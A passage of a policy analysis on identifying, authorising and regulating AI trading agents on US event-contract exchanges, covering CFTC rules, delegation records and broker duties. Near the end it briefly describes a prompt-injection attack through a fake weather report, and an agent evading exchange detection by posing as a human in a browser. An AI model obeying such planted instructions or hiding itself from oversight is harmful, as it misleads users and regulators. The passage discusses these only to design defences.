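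It is easy to name the owner of Maria's account but harder to identify its controller, the natural person who "actually directs the trading". The CFTC's instructions for Form 40 allow a sub-account to have more than one controller. A guide from FIA Tech, whose software firms use to file these reports, also pairs the owner of a futures account with a natural person as controller. Whoever fills in the form for an account run by an agent must therefore still name a person as controller.

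Maria is the obvious choice because she can stop the agent at any time, but she learns about its trades only after they happen, so it is hard to say that she "actually directs" them. The other candidate is the provider's employee who writes the agent's standing instructions. However, the CFTC's reporting rules treat all accounts that one person controls as a single account. If 1,000 of the provider's customers each held 200 contracts on the same outcome, the employee would control 200,000 contracts, more than the 125,000-contract threshold the CFTC proposed in July.

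Until now, mainly futures traders had to answer this question. According to Gayed, the data reporting rule of November 2026 moves fully collateralized event contracts into the reporting framework for futures. Firms that report large event-contract positions will therefore have to answer the question too.

### Europe's codes for algorithms

The European Union requires a code for the algorithm itself. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/580, a trading venue's order records must identify the person or algorithm within the member firm that made the investment decision, and the one responsible for executing it. For example, one program might decide to buy shares, while another splits the purchase into small orders and times them. A companion regulation, 2017/590, requires the same information in the reports that investment firms send to regulators about completed trades.

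The firm assigns the identification codes. Each must be unique to a set of program code or a trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently for that version of the algorithm. A regulator who sees the same identification code on a series of suspicious orders can then ask the firm for the program that generated them.

These rules would not necessarily reveal Maria's agent, because they cover algorithms inside the investment firm. If a customer's own software decides to trade, the firm leaves the investment-decision field blank and identifies the customer. The agent would need a code only if its provider were an investment firm making decisions for Maria.

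Event-contract exchanges could borrow from both systems. When many accounts make the same trade at the same moment, an exchange could use an algorithm code to check whether they all use one provider's agent, and an operator ID to find out whom to call.

### What event-contract exchanges ask of API traders

Traders accept Kalshi's developer agreement by using its API, according to Kalshi's *API Documentation*. The agreement requires API users to be members of the exchange and to provide an email address and phone number. Members are responsible for everything that happens under their API login, including what third parties do without permission. The exchange's rulebook also allows a member to have an "Authorized Trader", but Kalshi defines that as a natural person who is the member's employee or agent, so a member cannot nominate software.

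Customers can give an AI agent their own key. For example, *kalshi trading*, a skills.sh add-on for AI agents, takes the user's key ID and private key, then trades with play money unless a setting switches it to real money. Because the agent signs orders with the customer's key, Kalshi can tell them from the customer's own orders only if the customer created a separate key for the agent.

Polymarket's American exchange is also designed for human users. The rulebook of Polymarket US (2026) defines an authorised user as a natural person whom the customer permits to place orders. Each authorised user gets a separate ID and password. Brokers that carry customer accounts must send a distinct customer code with every order. Customers must honour trades made with their credentials, even trades they did not authorise, unless the exchange was at fault. An individual customer must also be able to see,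 change and withdraw every order in the account, so Maria should never let the agent hold her only login.

The exchange's agreement with individuals leaves it unclear whether Maria may use a commercial agent. Polymarket US's *PMUS Participant Agreement* (2025) forbids customers to give control of an account to "any other person or entity" except an authorised user. If the agent runs on Maria's laptop, she can argue that she has kept control, since software is neither a person nor an entity. If the provider runs it on its own servers and holds her credentials, she seems to have given control to a company, which cannot be an authorised user. The exchange could remove the doubt by approving particular providers or adding a category for software.

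Customers who come through a broker or software vendor receive a participant ID. According to Polymarket Exchange's *Partner FAQs*, each user has exactly one ID, which represents the person authorised to trade. The exchange attributes all the user's orders, trades and positions to that ID, so Maria's own trades and her agent's would share it. Polymarket Exchange also tells brokers to restrict API access to approved individuals and log all access to their systems, which might help to distinguish her trades from the agent's.

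None of these provisions requires a customer to name an agent's model or mark the agent's orders. They establish who must honour a trade, which is enough to run a market, but they do not give the exchange a record of which person or system chose it.

### Identifiers for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session or one customer's copy of a trading agent. Similarly, an ID for a particular Boeing 747 can also lead to information about other aircraft of that type. An agent's ID could lead to the name of its model, its safety certifications, any past incidents and a contact who can shut it down. The firm that deploys the agent would issue the ID, and people and businesses dealing with the agent would look it up. Chan and his co-authors think IDs are most justified where an AI system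 can have a large effect on the world, and they give financial transactions as an example.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and different co-authors, adds identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal person, and certification, in which a third party vouches for a claim about the agent, such as that it passed a test. A regulated exchange already has the account holder's name, so identity binding adds little there. The exchange would gain more from certification and from knowing which instance of an agent placed an order.

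### Authenticated delegation

An ID identifies an agent but does not show that Maria gave it permission to trade. Tobin South and co-authors address this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, two standards that websites already use. OAuth lets someone give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. The app receives a token, a piece of data that represents the permission. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement of who logged in.

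The proposal uses an identity token, an agent token and a delegation token. The service where Maria logs in issues the identity token, which identifies her. The agent token describes the agent and its provider. Maria then signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two and authorises that agent to act for her within stated limits. A broker that receives the tokens can check the signatures, the limits, the expiry date and whether Maria has withdrawn her permission.

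People tend to give agents instructions in ordinary language, such as "don't take big risks", which a broker's computer cannot reliably enforce. South and his co-authors therefore suggest translating them into precise permissions that the user can review. Maria might see "stake no more than $50 on any one event" and approve it or change the number.

The proposal suits brokers because it builds on login systems they may already run, but every firm in the chain has to interpret permissions the same way. A permission to trade "weather contracts" is of little use if the broker counts hurricane damage as weather and the exchange lists it under insurance.

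### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues describe the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A government or another trusted institution would issue each person only one credential. Websites could verify it but could not link a person's activity across sites, even with the issuer's help. One suggested use is to show that an AI agent acts for a real person.

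Such a credential adds less on a regulated exchange than it would on a social network. The broker has already established Maria's legal identity, which is stronger evidence than anonymous proof that she is human. A credential also would not stop the trader in the previous section who borrowed accounts from twenty acquaintances, because each of them is a real person with a valid credential. It would be more useful for anonymous trading on a blockchain, where one person can otherwise create any number of accounts.

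### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. It covers identifying agents, limiting what they may do, recording their actions and linking those actions to a human who authorised them. The standards under consideration include OAuth and OpenID Connect.

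The concept paper defines no official agent ID and asks for comments on basic matters, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should be permanent or last only for one task. It also focuses on agents inside organisations, where an employer controls both the staff and the computers. Maria's agent operates across a provider, a broker and an exchange, none of which controls the others. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private firms, but a broker that had adopted one could cite that as evidence of reasonable care.

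### Payment networks and "know your agent"

Card companies have gone further because shopping agents already need to pay. An online shop has to tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot, and a bank has to know whether the customer agreed to the purchase. Companies that sell these checks call them "know your agent", after "know your customer" (KYC).

| Scheme | What the record contains | Who issues it | Who checks it |
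|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (2025) | A signature on each web request, with the time and the agent's purpose | The agent signs with a key that Visa lists | The shop |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay (2025) | A substitute card number tied to one agent and the customer's permissions | Mastercard, after registering the agent | Mastercard and the customer's bank |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025) | Signed "mandates" that record what the customer asked for or approved | The customer, through a device or app | The shop, the payment network and the bank |
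| Trulioo's Digital Agent Passport (2025) | The agent's developer, a check on its code and the user's consent | Trulioo, an identity-checking company | The business that deals with the agent |

Google's protocol has the closest parallel to event-contract trading. A customer who is present approves the exact goods and price, while one who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" in advance, such as permission to buy concert tickets below a certain price when they go on sale. Maria's agent always acts on advance instructions, but her instruction to make money is far vaguer than an order for tickets. A mandate could prove that she gave the instruction, but it might not help anyone decide whether the instruction covered a particular trade.

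The card networks can also impose their schemes by contract, because shops and banks need access to the networks. A cardholder can dispute a purchase afterwards, whereas a trader usually cannot dispute a trade. If a broker cancelled Maria's winning trade because of a faulty mandate, the person on the other side would object to being affected by a problem with her paperwork.

### Agent registries on a blockchain

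A blockchain is a shared ledger that no single firm controls. Under ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in 2025, anyone can register an agent and receive a token that points to a file with the agent's name, description and internet addresses. Separate registries hold customers' feedback and the results of independent checks. Other users, or their software, can look up these records without a company's permission.

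Anyone can register an agent, so a registry entry does not prove who owns the agent. The owner can also transfer the token, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good reputation and attach different software to it. A US exchange could accept a registry entry as additional information, but it would still need to link the agent to a customer itself.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works on connecting agents to blockchains. It explains that a private key is a bearer asset, so whoever holds it controls the money, and that a completed transaction is irreversible. A regulated exchange can cancel an API key and freeze an account, so Maria is safer there, provided somebody notices the problem in time. The paper also proposes a "Policy Decision Record", a standard, verifiable record of how a system applied its rules to an agent's action.

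### A delegation record for Maria's agent

A delegation record for Maria's agent could combine parts of these proposals. No exchange or regulator has prescribed the version below, and its dates and amounts are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Maria, under her customer number at the broker | The broker, which verified her identity |
| Agent | Instance 7, with its own signing key and the provider's 24-hour contact | The provider |
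| Model and version | The developer's name for the exact version, and a digital fingerprint of the standing instructions | The provider, and the developer for the model |
| Permitted contracts | Temperature and inflation contracts on one named exchange | Maria |
| Order limit | $50 on any one event | Maria |
| Loss limit | $200, counting settled losses and all money at risk | Maria |
| Sub-agents | May do research but may not place orders | Maria and the provider |
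| Validity | 1 July to 31 July 2027 | The broker |
| Revocation | Maria, the provider or the broker may cancel at any time | The broker, which keeps the current status |
| Signatures | Maria, the provider and the broker | Anyone with their public keys |

The digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text of the standing instructions. Changing even one word changes the code, so the provider can withhold the instructions from the broker now and still prove later which ones it used.

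Maria's only instruction to the agent was to make money, so these limits would probably start as the provider's defaults. The record should show which limits she changed and which she accepted on a sign-up screen. Otherwise, a reader might think that Maria, a novice, had carefully designed her own risk controls.

On 8 July at 10:14, the agent decides to buy 100 Yes contracts at 40 cents on New York reaching 90°F that day. It creates an order for $40, attaches the number of the delegation record and signs the message with its own key. The broker checks the signature, confirms that the record is still valid and finds that temperature contracts are on the permitted list. The order is also below the $50 limit for one event.

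The broker then checks the loss limit. The agent has already lost $85 on settled contracts and has $60 at risk in open ones. With the new order, Maria could lose at most $85 + $60 + $40 = $185, ignoring fees, so the broker accepts it. The broker forwards the order to the exchange with Maria's customer code and the record number. The exchange stores both but does not show them to other traders.

Sixty contracts trade immediately, and the order for the other forty stays open until someone sells. At 10:17 the agent tries to spend $30 on an inflation contract. That would raise the possible loss to $215, so the broker refuses the order and records the reason, as in Algithami's proposed decision record.

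At 10:20 Maria checks her phone and revokes the agent's permission. The broker cancels the forty contracts still waiting to be filled and blocks new orders. Maria still owns the sixty contracts that cost her $24, because revocation cannot undo a completed trade. She must decide herself whether to hold or sell them.

### What the signatures prove

If all the signatures are valid, the broker knows that something with access to the agent's key sent the order, and that something with access to Maria's credentials approved the limits. The order itself doesn't show which model chose the trade, so the broker relies on the provider's record. The provider might have recorded the wrong version or switched to a cheaper model without updating the record. The agent's own answer is not a reliable substitute, because language models often misidentify their version.

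Remote attestation can provide better evidence. Special hardware measures the software running on a computer and signs the result. This works best if the provider runs the model on its own machines. If the provider uses a developer's model over the internet, the hardware can show only that the provider's program contacted the developer's service. The developer would also have to sign a statement of which model version produced each answer.

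A valid record is also no evidence that a trade was lawful. The agent could stay within every limit in the table while trading against another account that Maria owned. A trade outside the limits might breach her instructions but still be lawful.

### When the agent changes

The European rule assumes that a firm can assign a code to a version of an algorithm. That is harder with AI agents because their behaviour depends on more than the program and the model. In Prediction Arena, for example, the models kept notes and received summaries of their past mistakes. Two agents with the same model and instructions could therefore trade differently after a month, and a single agent could trade differently at the end of the month than it did at the start.

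A new ID after every note would produce thousands of IDs that nobody could interpret. It seems better to require a new record when the provider changes the model, the standing instructions or the tools, and to store dated copies of the notes separately. The provider should also ask for Maria's approval if the change gives the agent new powers. If it only replaces the model with a slightly newer version, it might just need to notify her.

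Agents can also create sub-agents to work on parts of a task. OAuth's token exchange method can already record the chain of delegation from Maria to her agent to a sub-agent. Each sub-agent should receive no more authority than the agent that created it, and the broker should count trades by the agent and all its sub-agents against one shared limit. With separate $200 loss limits, five sub-agents could lose $1,000 of Maria's money even if every order passed its check.

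### Stolen keys and unidentified agents

A thief who copies the agent's key can produce valid signatures. Keeping the key in secure hardware makes it hard to copy, and tokens that expire within minutes limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. Maria or the broker also needs a way to revoke the record without going through the agent, since a thief who controls the agent could intercept the request.

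An attacker may not need the key if they can use what security researchers call prompt injection. For example, someone who wants to sell an overpriced contract could publish a fake weather report containing hidden instructions to buy it. If the agent reads the page and follows them, it will sign a genuine order with its own key. The delegation record cannot be used to detect this attack, but the $50 limit on one event would restrict the damage.

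An agent that does not identify itself is the hardest case for any identification scheme. If it can use a web browser, it can log in with Maria's password and click the same buttons she would, leaving no separate API key to distinguish its orders from hers. The exchange could look for unusually fast reactions or trading at all hours, but an agent can wait between clicks, and some people also trade at nearly all hours. A personhood credential would not help if Maria presented it at login and then let the agent take over.

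Users also have a reason to hide their agents if identification leads to extra checks, lower limits or higher fees. An exchange could counter this by giving identified agents faster connections and prohibiting customers from concealing them. CME already has a similar rule against inaccurately marking orders as manual or automated. A ban on concealment would not stop every customer from hiding an agent, but it would let the exchange act against those it caught without first proving manipulation.

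### Privacy

A permanent public ID would make Maria's agent easy to follow across markets. Other traders could learn its habits and trade ahead of it, and anyone who connected the ID to Maria would know how much she had won or lost. Publishing the delegation record would be worse, because a manipulator who knew her loss limit could work out when the agent would have to stop buying.

CME avoids most of this by hiding operator IDs from other traders. An exchange could also give the agent a different ID from the one it uses elsewhere, with the broker keeping a record that links the two. That would make it harder for exchanges to notice manipulation that spans several markets, such as an agent pushing up a price on one exchange to profit on another. The CFTC would have to ask the broker to connect the IDs. An exchange that admits customers directly has no broker, so it would have to keep the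 link to Maria's legal identity itself and give it to the CFTC on request.

### Who could require identifiers

An exchange could act first by requiring agent identifiers in its rulebook. A designated contract market (DCM) can usually put a new rule into effect as soon as ten business days after certifying to the CFTC that the rule complies with the law. It must also give traders impartial access, so it could not demand a delegation record from independent providers while exempting a partner's agent. The exchange would risk losing traders to a rival that requires less information.

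A CFTC requirement would remove that risk among US exchanges. Section 16.02 of its regulations already lets the agency require more information with exchanges' daily trade data. It could ask for a marker on orders from AI agents, or add the provider's name to the customer files that exchanges will have to send each morning under the new data rule, according to Gayed. Requiring a detailed delegation record would probably take a new rule and a public comment period.

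Brokers could require a record through their customer agreements, and they are best placed to check it because they see an order before the exchange does. But a broker cannot make a developer disclose which version of a model answered a request. The provider would have to require that disclosure in its own contract with the developer, and a small provider may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company.

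## Duties of those who supply, connect and host trading agents

The firm that supplies Maria's agent may have to register with the CFTC before it takes customers. A registered firm must supervise its business, keep records and let inspectors examine them, whereas an ordinary software company has far fewer obligations to the CFTC. The broker and the exchange are already regulated, and they must control some of the risks in the orders they let through.

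### When a provider becomes a trading advisor

The CEA defines a commodity trading advisor (CTA) as someone who, for compensation or profit, is in the business of advising others on trading futures, swaps and similar contracts. Selling software can count as giving advice. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the federal appeals court in New York considered a program that generated buy and sell signals for currency futures. The court held that the seller was a CTA. It also held that free-speech protection did not excuse the seller from registering, because the seller had instructed customers to follow every signal without second-guessing it. Maria has even less to do than those customers, because her agent acts on its own signals before she sees them.

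A commodity trading advisor with no more than 15 clients in the past year need not register if it does not present itself to the public as an advisor. A provider that advertises its agent cannot use this exemption. Regulation 4.14(a)(9) matters more for software. It exempts an advisor that neither directs client accounts nor tailors its advice to particular clients' positions or circumstances. The CFTC adopted it in 2000 after a federal court ruled that the agency could not require publishers of impersonal trading advice to register.

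Under the CFTC's definition, a firm directs an account if an agreement authorises it to cause trades there "without the client's specific authorization". A provider that runs Maria's agent on its own servers meets this definition, because she agreed to let the agent trade and approves none of the trades. The provider would therefore need to register as a CTA unless another exemption applied.

The answer is less certain if Maria downloads the agent and runs it on her laptop. The provider can argue that it sold her a tool and has no authority over her account. It would still have to show that the agent's advice is not tailored to her, which is difficult if the agent reads her balance and holdings before every trade. Raven-Agent's staking formula, for example, would stake ten times as much for a customer with $1,000 as for one with $100. The exemption excludes advice "based on" a client's positions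 or circumstances, and these stakes are plainly based on the customer's balance, even if the provider replies that every customer gets the same formula.

A registered CTA must join the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body. Before directing a client's account, it must give the client a document disclosing its fees, conflicts of interest and past performance. It must also keep records of its clients and their trades. An exempt CTA avoids most of these duties, but it must still follow the CEA's ban on fraud by trading advisors and the CFTC's rules on advertising hypothetical results. A provider that promoted its agent with a replay of old trades, like the 42 that Wang and colleagues tested, would have to warn of the limits of such results.

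The developer of the underlying model fits the definition less well. A company that sells general-purpose AI to thousands of businesses is not obviously in the business of advising on derivatives, even if one customer uses it to build a trading agent. The company would have a weaker case if it offered its own trading assistant. CFTC chairman Selig expects many tools that let people develop strategies and seek financial advice through a chat window, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*.

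### Public's fixed rules and Maria's free agent

A provider can leave more of the decision with its user, as the investing app Public does with the agents it offers on Kalshi. As Grigera Naón describes it, the user chooses a strategy and explains it to the app's AI, which turns it into a visual plan. The plan might only send an alert when the odds change, or it might buy and sell automatically. The user must approve the plan before the agent can act. The plan then runs as fixed code, and the agent cannot trade outside the approved conditions.

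A user might approve a plan to buy 100 Yes contracts on a December interest-rate cut if the price falls below 40 cents. Once approved, the plan runs as a fixed-rule bot, even though an AI model helped write it. If the Federal Reserve's chair then rules out a cut and the price drops to 39 cents, the program buys anyway. Maria's agent could read the news and decide not to buy, but it could also decide to buy something she has never heard of.

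| | Public's agents | Maria's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the strategy | The user, whose request the AI turns into rules | The agent |
| What the user approves | The conditions for each alert or trade | The goal of making money |
| What places the orders | Fixed code | A model that makes a new choice each time |
| Best evidence of the user's intention | The approved plan | One general instruction |
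| Does the provider direct the account? | Arguably not, if the plan is specific | Probably, if the provider runs the agent |

The CFTC has not said whether approving a plan counts as specific authorization of the trades that follow. The closest guide is Regulation 166.2, which forbids brokers from trading for a customer without permission. Under it, a customer specifically authorizes a trade by naming the precise contract and the exact amount. The order for 100 contracts on a December cut would pass this test, even though the customer left the timing to a program. A plan to "buy any inflation contract that looks cheap" would fail because the software would choose both the contract and the number.

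A user's approval also does not settle whether the AI gave advice. If a user asks to buy below 40 cents and the AI writes that down, it has only translated an instruction. If the user asks what price would be sensible and the AI suggests 40 cents after looking at the user's portfolio, it has given tailored advice. A provider that wants to rely on the user's approval should keep the whole conversation as well as the final plan. It should also test whether its plans match what users ask for, because a user may miss a mistake in a diagram.

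A registered futures broker generally does not need a separate CTA registration for advice it gives as part of its brokerage business. An app that is already a broker can therefore offer an agent more easily than an independent software company, but it also has to supervise the agent.

### Introducing brokers and passive software

A provider might also need to register as an introducing broker if it solicits or accepts orders for derivatives for compensation. Between 2002 and the late 2000s, CFTC staff wrote letters on when software companies could avoid registering. The law firm Katten's guide, *CFTC Framework for Technology Service Vendors (TSVs)*, derives six conditions from these letters. Under three of these conditions, the software must not produce express buy or sell signals, its customers must already have their own broker, and the vendor must take no payment from that broker.

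The staff relaxed these conditions on 17 March 2026 in Letter 26-09 to Phantom, which makes software for holding crypto assets. Phantom wanted to let its users trade event contracts and other derivatives through its app. In this no-action letter, the staff promise not to recommend enforcement if Phantom keeps to the facts it described. Phantom may market contracts, introduce users to particular brokers or exchanges, and take a share of the revenue. Valdez, Yatter and colleagues (2026) note in *What the CFTC's New No-Action Relief Really Means for Self-Custody Crypto Wallets* that the letter protects only Phantom, so another company would have to ask for its own.

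That changed on 17 September 2026, when the staff extended similar relief to providers of passive software in general through Letter 26-25, as Newsroom America reported. The limit to passive software matters for trading agents. The relief in the March letter depended on Phantom never holding users' assets, never generating express buy or sell signals and never exercising discretion over the routing or execution of orders. Maria's agent decides what to buy and then buys it, so its provider could hardly call it passive. Public's fixed plans are a closer case, because the user sets the conditions but the software sends the order.

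The March letter also required Phantom and each partner to accept joint and several liability for Phantom's violations in this business. The CFTC could then pursue Phantom, the partner or both for the full amount. An exchange or broker that signs such an agreement has reason to inspect the software before connecting it. The arrangement would suit trading agents too, but so far CFTC staff have offered it to firms whose software makes no trading decisions.

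A provider like Maria's may not be an introducing broker. The CFTC's definition excludes a CTA that either only manages accounts under a power of attorney or does not charge by the trade. If the provider registers as a CTA and charges Maria a monthly fee, it probably does not need the passive-software letters. If it avoids CTA registration by calling itself a software vendor, it cannot easily rely on that exclusion. Relief from broker registration would not help it either, because Letter 26-09, as Katten points out, does not exempt a company from other requirements of the CEA.

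Staff letters are risky for a business to rely on, since staff can change them and they do not bind the commissioners. In March, Selig directed staff to reduce this kind of piecemeal relief and asked them for guidance on when software developers must register, according to Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency's Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda*. By May the agency was preparing a formal rule on this, as Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Chair Michael Selig Signals Push for Formal Regulations Clarifying Broker Registration* (2026) reported. The rule would concern software that does not hold customers' assets, such as wallets and trading interfaces. Many trading agents fit that description, so the agency will have to decide whether software that chooses trades belongs in the same category as software that displays prices.

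### The broker's duty to supervise

CFTC Rule 166.3 requires every registered firm to "diligently supervise" how its partners, officers, employees and agents handle the customer accounts that the firm carries, operates, advises or introduces. The firm must also supervise their other work for the business. The rule applies to Maria's broker, and to her provider if the provider is a CTA. It also applies to a provider that should have registered but did not, because it covers anyone "required to be registered".

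The CFTC can prove a violation of Rule 166.3 by showing that a firm's supervisory system was inadequate, or that the firm had a sound system and did not use it. It does not have to prove that anyone manipulated a market or cheated a customer. The rule is therefore unusually useful when an AI agent placed the orders, because the CFTC does not have to show what the agent or its user intended.

The rule's wording fits Maria's AI agent poorly, because the CFTC used "agents" to mean people and firms that work for the registrant, and her agent works for her. Her broker can therefore argue that it must supervise only its own staff, not a customer's software. But its staff decide whether to accept the connection, which limits to set and how to respond to an alert, and the broker must supervise those decisions.

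A broker can be penalized for carelessly handling a single customer's account. In 2013, the CFTC fined FCStone $1.5 million for poor supervision after the broker let a customer build up a position in natural gas options that the customer could not afford. FCStone had to take over the account and lost about $127 million. A fully collateralized event contract cannot leave a broker with a customer's debt in this way, so the broker would be more likely to be penalized for ignoring signs that an agent was disrupting the market.

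Regulation 1.73 more specifically requires a futures commission merchant that is a member of a clearing house to set limits for each customer account, based on factors such as the size of orders and positions. If the merchant accepts electronic orders, it must screen them automatically against those limits. Maria's broker cannot satisfy the rule by having an employee review her trades in the evening. The regulation does not cover introducing brokers.

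The broker also needs the right permission on file. Under Regulation 166.2, a customer can designate a "person" to control the account or authorise the broker in writing to trade without specific instructions. Software is not a person, so if the provider runs the agent, Maria's paperwork should name the provider as the controller. A form that names only "Instance 7" might not be a valid designation.

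None of these broker rules protects a user who trades directly with an exchange. If the CFTC adopts its December 2026 proposal to give each direct retail trader a designated broker, Rule 166.3 would cover those accounts too. Regulation 1.73 might not, because an introducing broker could serve as the designated broker.

### Knight Capital and the SEC's market access rule

Securities brokers have a stricter rule, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. The broker must have controls that block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, so it cannot rely solely on the checks in a customer's software. The broker must review the system every year, and its chief executive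 must certify it.

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. In July 2012 Knight updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held an old, unused function called Power Peg, and the update reused the setting that had once switched it on. Years earlier, Knight had also moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

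When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending small orders and kept sending them after it had filled the large ones. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty in October 2013.

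Several ordinary controls would have reduced the damage. Knight had no written requirement for a second technician to check the installation. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those began to malfunction too.

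Maria's agent could make a smaller version of the same mistake. If it buys $40 of contracts but receives no confirmation, it may treat the order as failed and keep trying. Twelve such orders would spend $480 of her $500, and each would pass a $50 limit on order size. Only a limit on their combined value would stop the agent. One faulty update could also affect all of a provider's customers at once. If 10,000 customers held $500 each, up to $5 million could enter a few thinly traded contracts in minutes, and no single broker would necessarily see more than a small part of it.

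Rule 15c3-5 does not apply to event contracts that trade as futures or swaps. A broker that serves both markets could voluntarily apply its securities controls to event contracts. If it did not, it would have trouble justifying that choice to the CFTC.

Securities regulation also covers the people who design trading programs. Since January 2017, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US securities brokers, has required employees to register if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in shares. These employees, and those who supervise that work day to day, must pass a traders' exam. If a broker buys a finished algorithm from an outside company, the employee who monitors its performance must register. FINRA wanted at least one accountable person to understand both the program and the trading rules.

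The CFTC has no equivalent to FINRA's approach. At a registered commodity trading advisor, people who recruit clients normally have to register, as do their supervisors, but an engineer who writes the agent's standing instructions usually does not. FINRA's approach would also cover few of the people who train general AI models, since they do not work for brokers. A provider could still adopt the idea by requiring a named employee who understands manipulation law to approve the agent's instructions.

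### What the exchange must control

An exchange must prevent manipulation, price distortion and disruption of settlement. It must monitor trading in real time and be able to reconstruct what happened. CFTC regulations also require it to have risk controls, including the ability to pause or halt trading. These duties apply whether the orders come from people or software.

In 2015 the CFTC proposed much more detailed requirements, called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Several incidents had worried the agency, including Knight's losses and the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share and futures prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The proposal would have required firms that used algorithms to limit the size, price and frequency of their orders, test their programs, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Exchanges and clearing brokers would have needed their own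 controls. Some trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time.

The most disputed provision would have required trading firms to keep their source code in a repository and show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena. The firms regarded their code as their most valuable secret and feared the government would leak it. In 2016 the CFTC proposed a revision that required a subpoena or a special demand approved by the commissioners. The revision also limited the main requirements to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day.

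The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020. The majority considered it too prescriptive and likely to become outdated, and pointed out that exchanges and firms had improved their own controls in the meantime. Supporters replied that without binding rules for trading firms, protection would depend on how diligent each exchange was.

Parts of the proposal would have worked badly for AI agents. The source code of Maria's agent would show which tools it could use and which limits applied, but not why it made a trade, which would depend on the model's billions of numerical settings and the text it read that day. The volume threshold was also designed for large futures contracts, whereas 20,000 event contracts at one cent each cost $200. The requirements for testing and for a way to cancel every order would have been useful, but with the proposal withdrawn, no CFTC rule imposes them on the provider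 of a trading agent.

The CFTC adopted three electronic trading risk principles in place of Regulation AT and published them in January 2021. An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions linked to electronic trading. It must put every electronic order through its own controls before the order trades. It must also promptly tell CFTC staff about a significant disruption, then explain the cause and the remedy. Each exchange may choose its own controls, provided they are reasonably designed for its market.

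A disruption in this sense is an event that significantly interferes with the exchange's operation or with other people's ability to trade. An agent could cause one by flooding the exchange with a million messages. Pushing a price from 40 to 45 cents with a few misleading orders would not be a disruption, so an exchange could miss it and still comply fully with the risk principles. The exchange has to find such trading under its separate duty to prevent manipulation. Traders who believe the exchange failed in these duties may also try to sue it, under special conditions set by the CEA.

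An exchange has limited freedom to refuse agents because it must give traders impartial access. The CFTC published an interpretation of that requirement on 5 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Issues Interpretation on Impartial Access Requirements for Contract Markets* (2026). An exchange can most easily defend conditions that are based on risk and apply to everyone, such as a test that all automated systems must pass before they connect. In 2026 the CFTC also proposed rules on conflicts of interest, which cover exchanges that share an owner with a futures broker. The same conflict arises when an exchange's affiliate supplies trading agents, because the exchange would earn money from software it has to police.

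### The 2024 advisory and Selig's plans

In an advisory of 5 December 2024, CFTC staff told exchanges, clearing houses, brokers, trading advisors and other regulated firms that their existing duties still apply when they use AI, including AI bought from another company. Staff expected the firms to assess the risks and update their policies and procedures as needed. The uses they discussed included matching orders, monitoring markets and managing risk.

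The advisory created no new obligations, but it makes clear that Maria's broker cannot excuse a mistake by blaming a vendor's AI. It gives less guidance on Maria's own agent because it covers AI that regulated firms use, not AI that their customers bring. An unregistered provider could conclude that the advisory was not addressed to it, which is another reason the question of registration matters so much.

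The CFTC, chaired by Selig since December 2025, set up an Innovation Task Force in March 2026 whose work includes AI and autonomous systems. In May, Selig said that the agency might regulate the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated entities (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). His remarks to WatersTechnology suggest that he is thinking mainly of trading and financial advice. In an August article in *The Economist*, he called derivatives markets "increasingly autonomous ecosystems", but Charltons Quantum's *Chairman Selig Outlines Innovation Led Approach to Crypto, Stablecoins and Derivatives Regulation* stresses that the article imposed no duties on anyone.

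On 28 October, the task force held its first public forum, on what the CFTC (2026) called "artificial intelligence and agentic finance". One session considered where agents fit into trading arrangements and which CFTC requirements might apply when they act for someone, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). In the main speech, Selig imagined a refrigerator that earns income from the cryptocurrency Ether and spends it on groceries. He asked whether its developer would have to register, who would be responsible for what it did, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades.

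EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that Selig said agents could give small traders the kind of risk management that institutions have. But he warned that agents might make unexpected choices when markets shift, and that agents built on similar models might trade in the same direction. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for suggestions.

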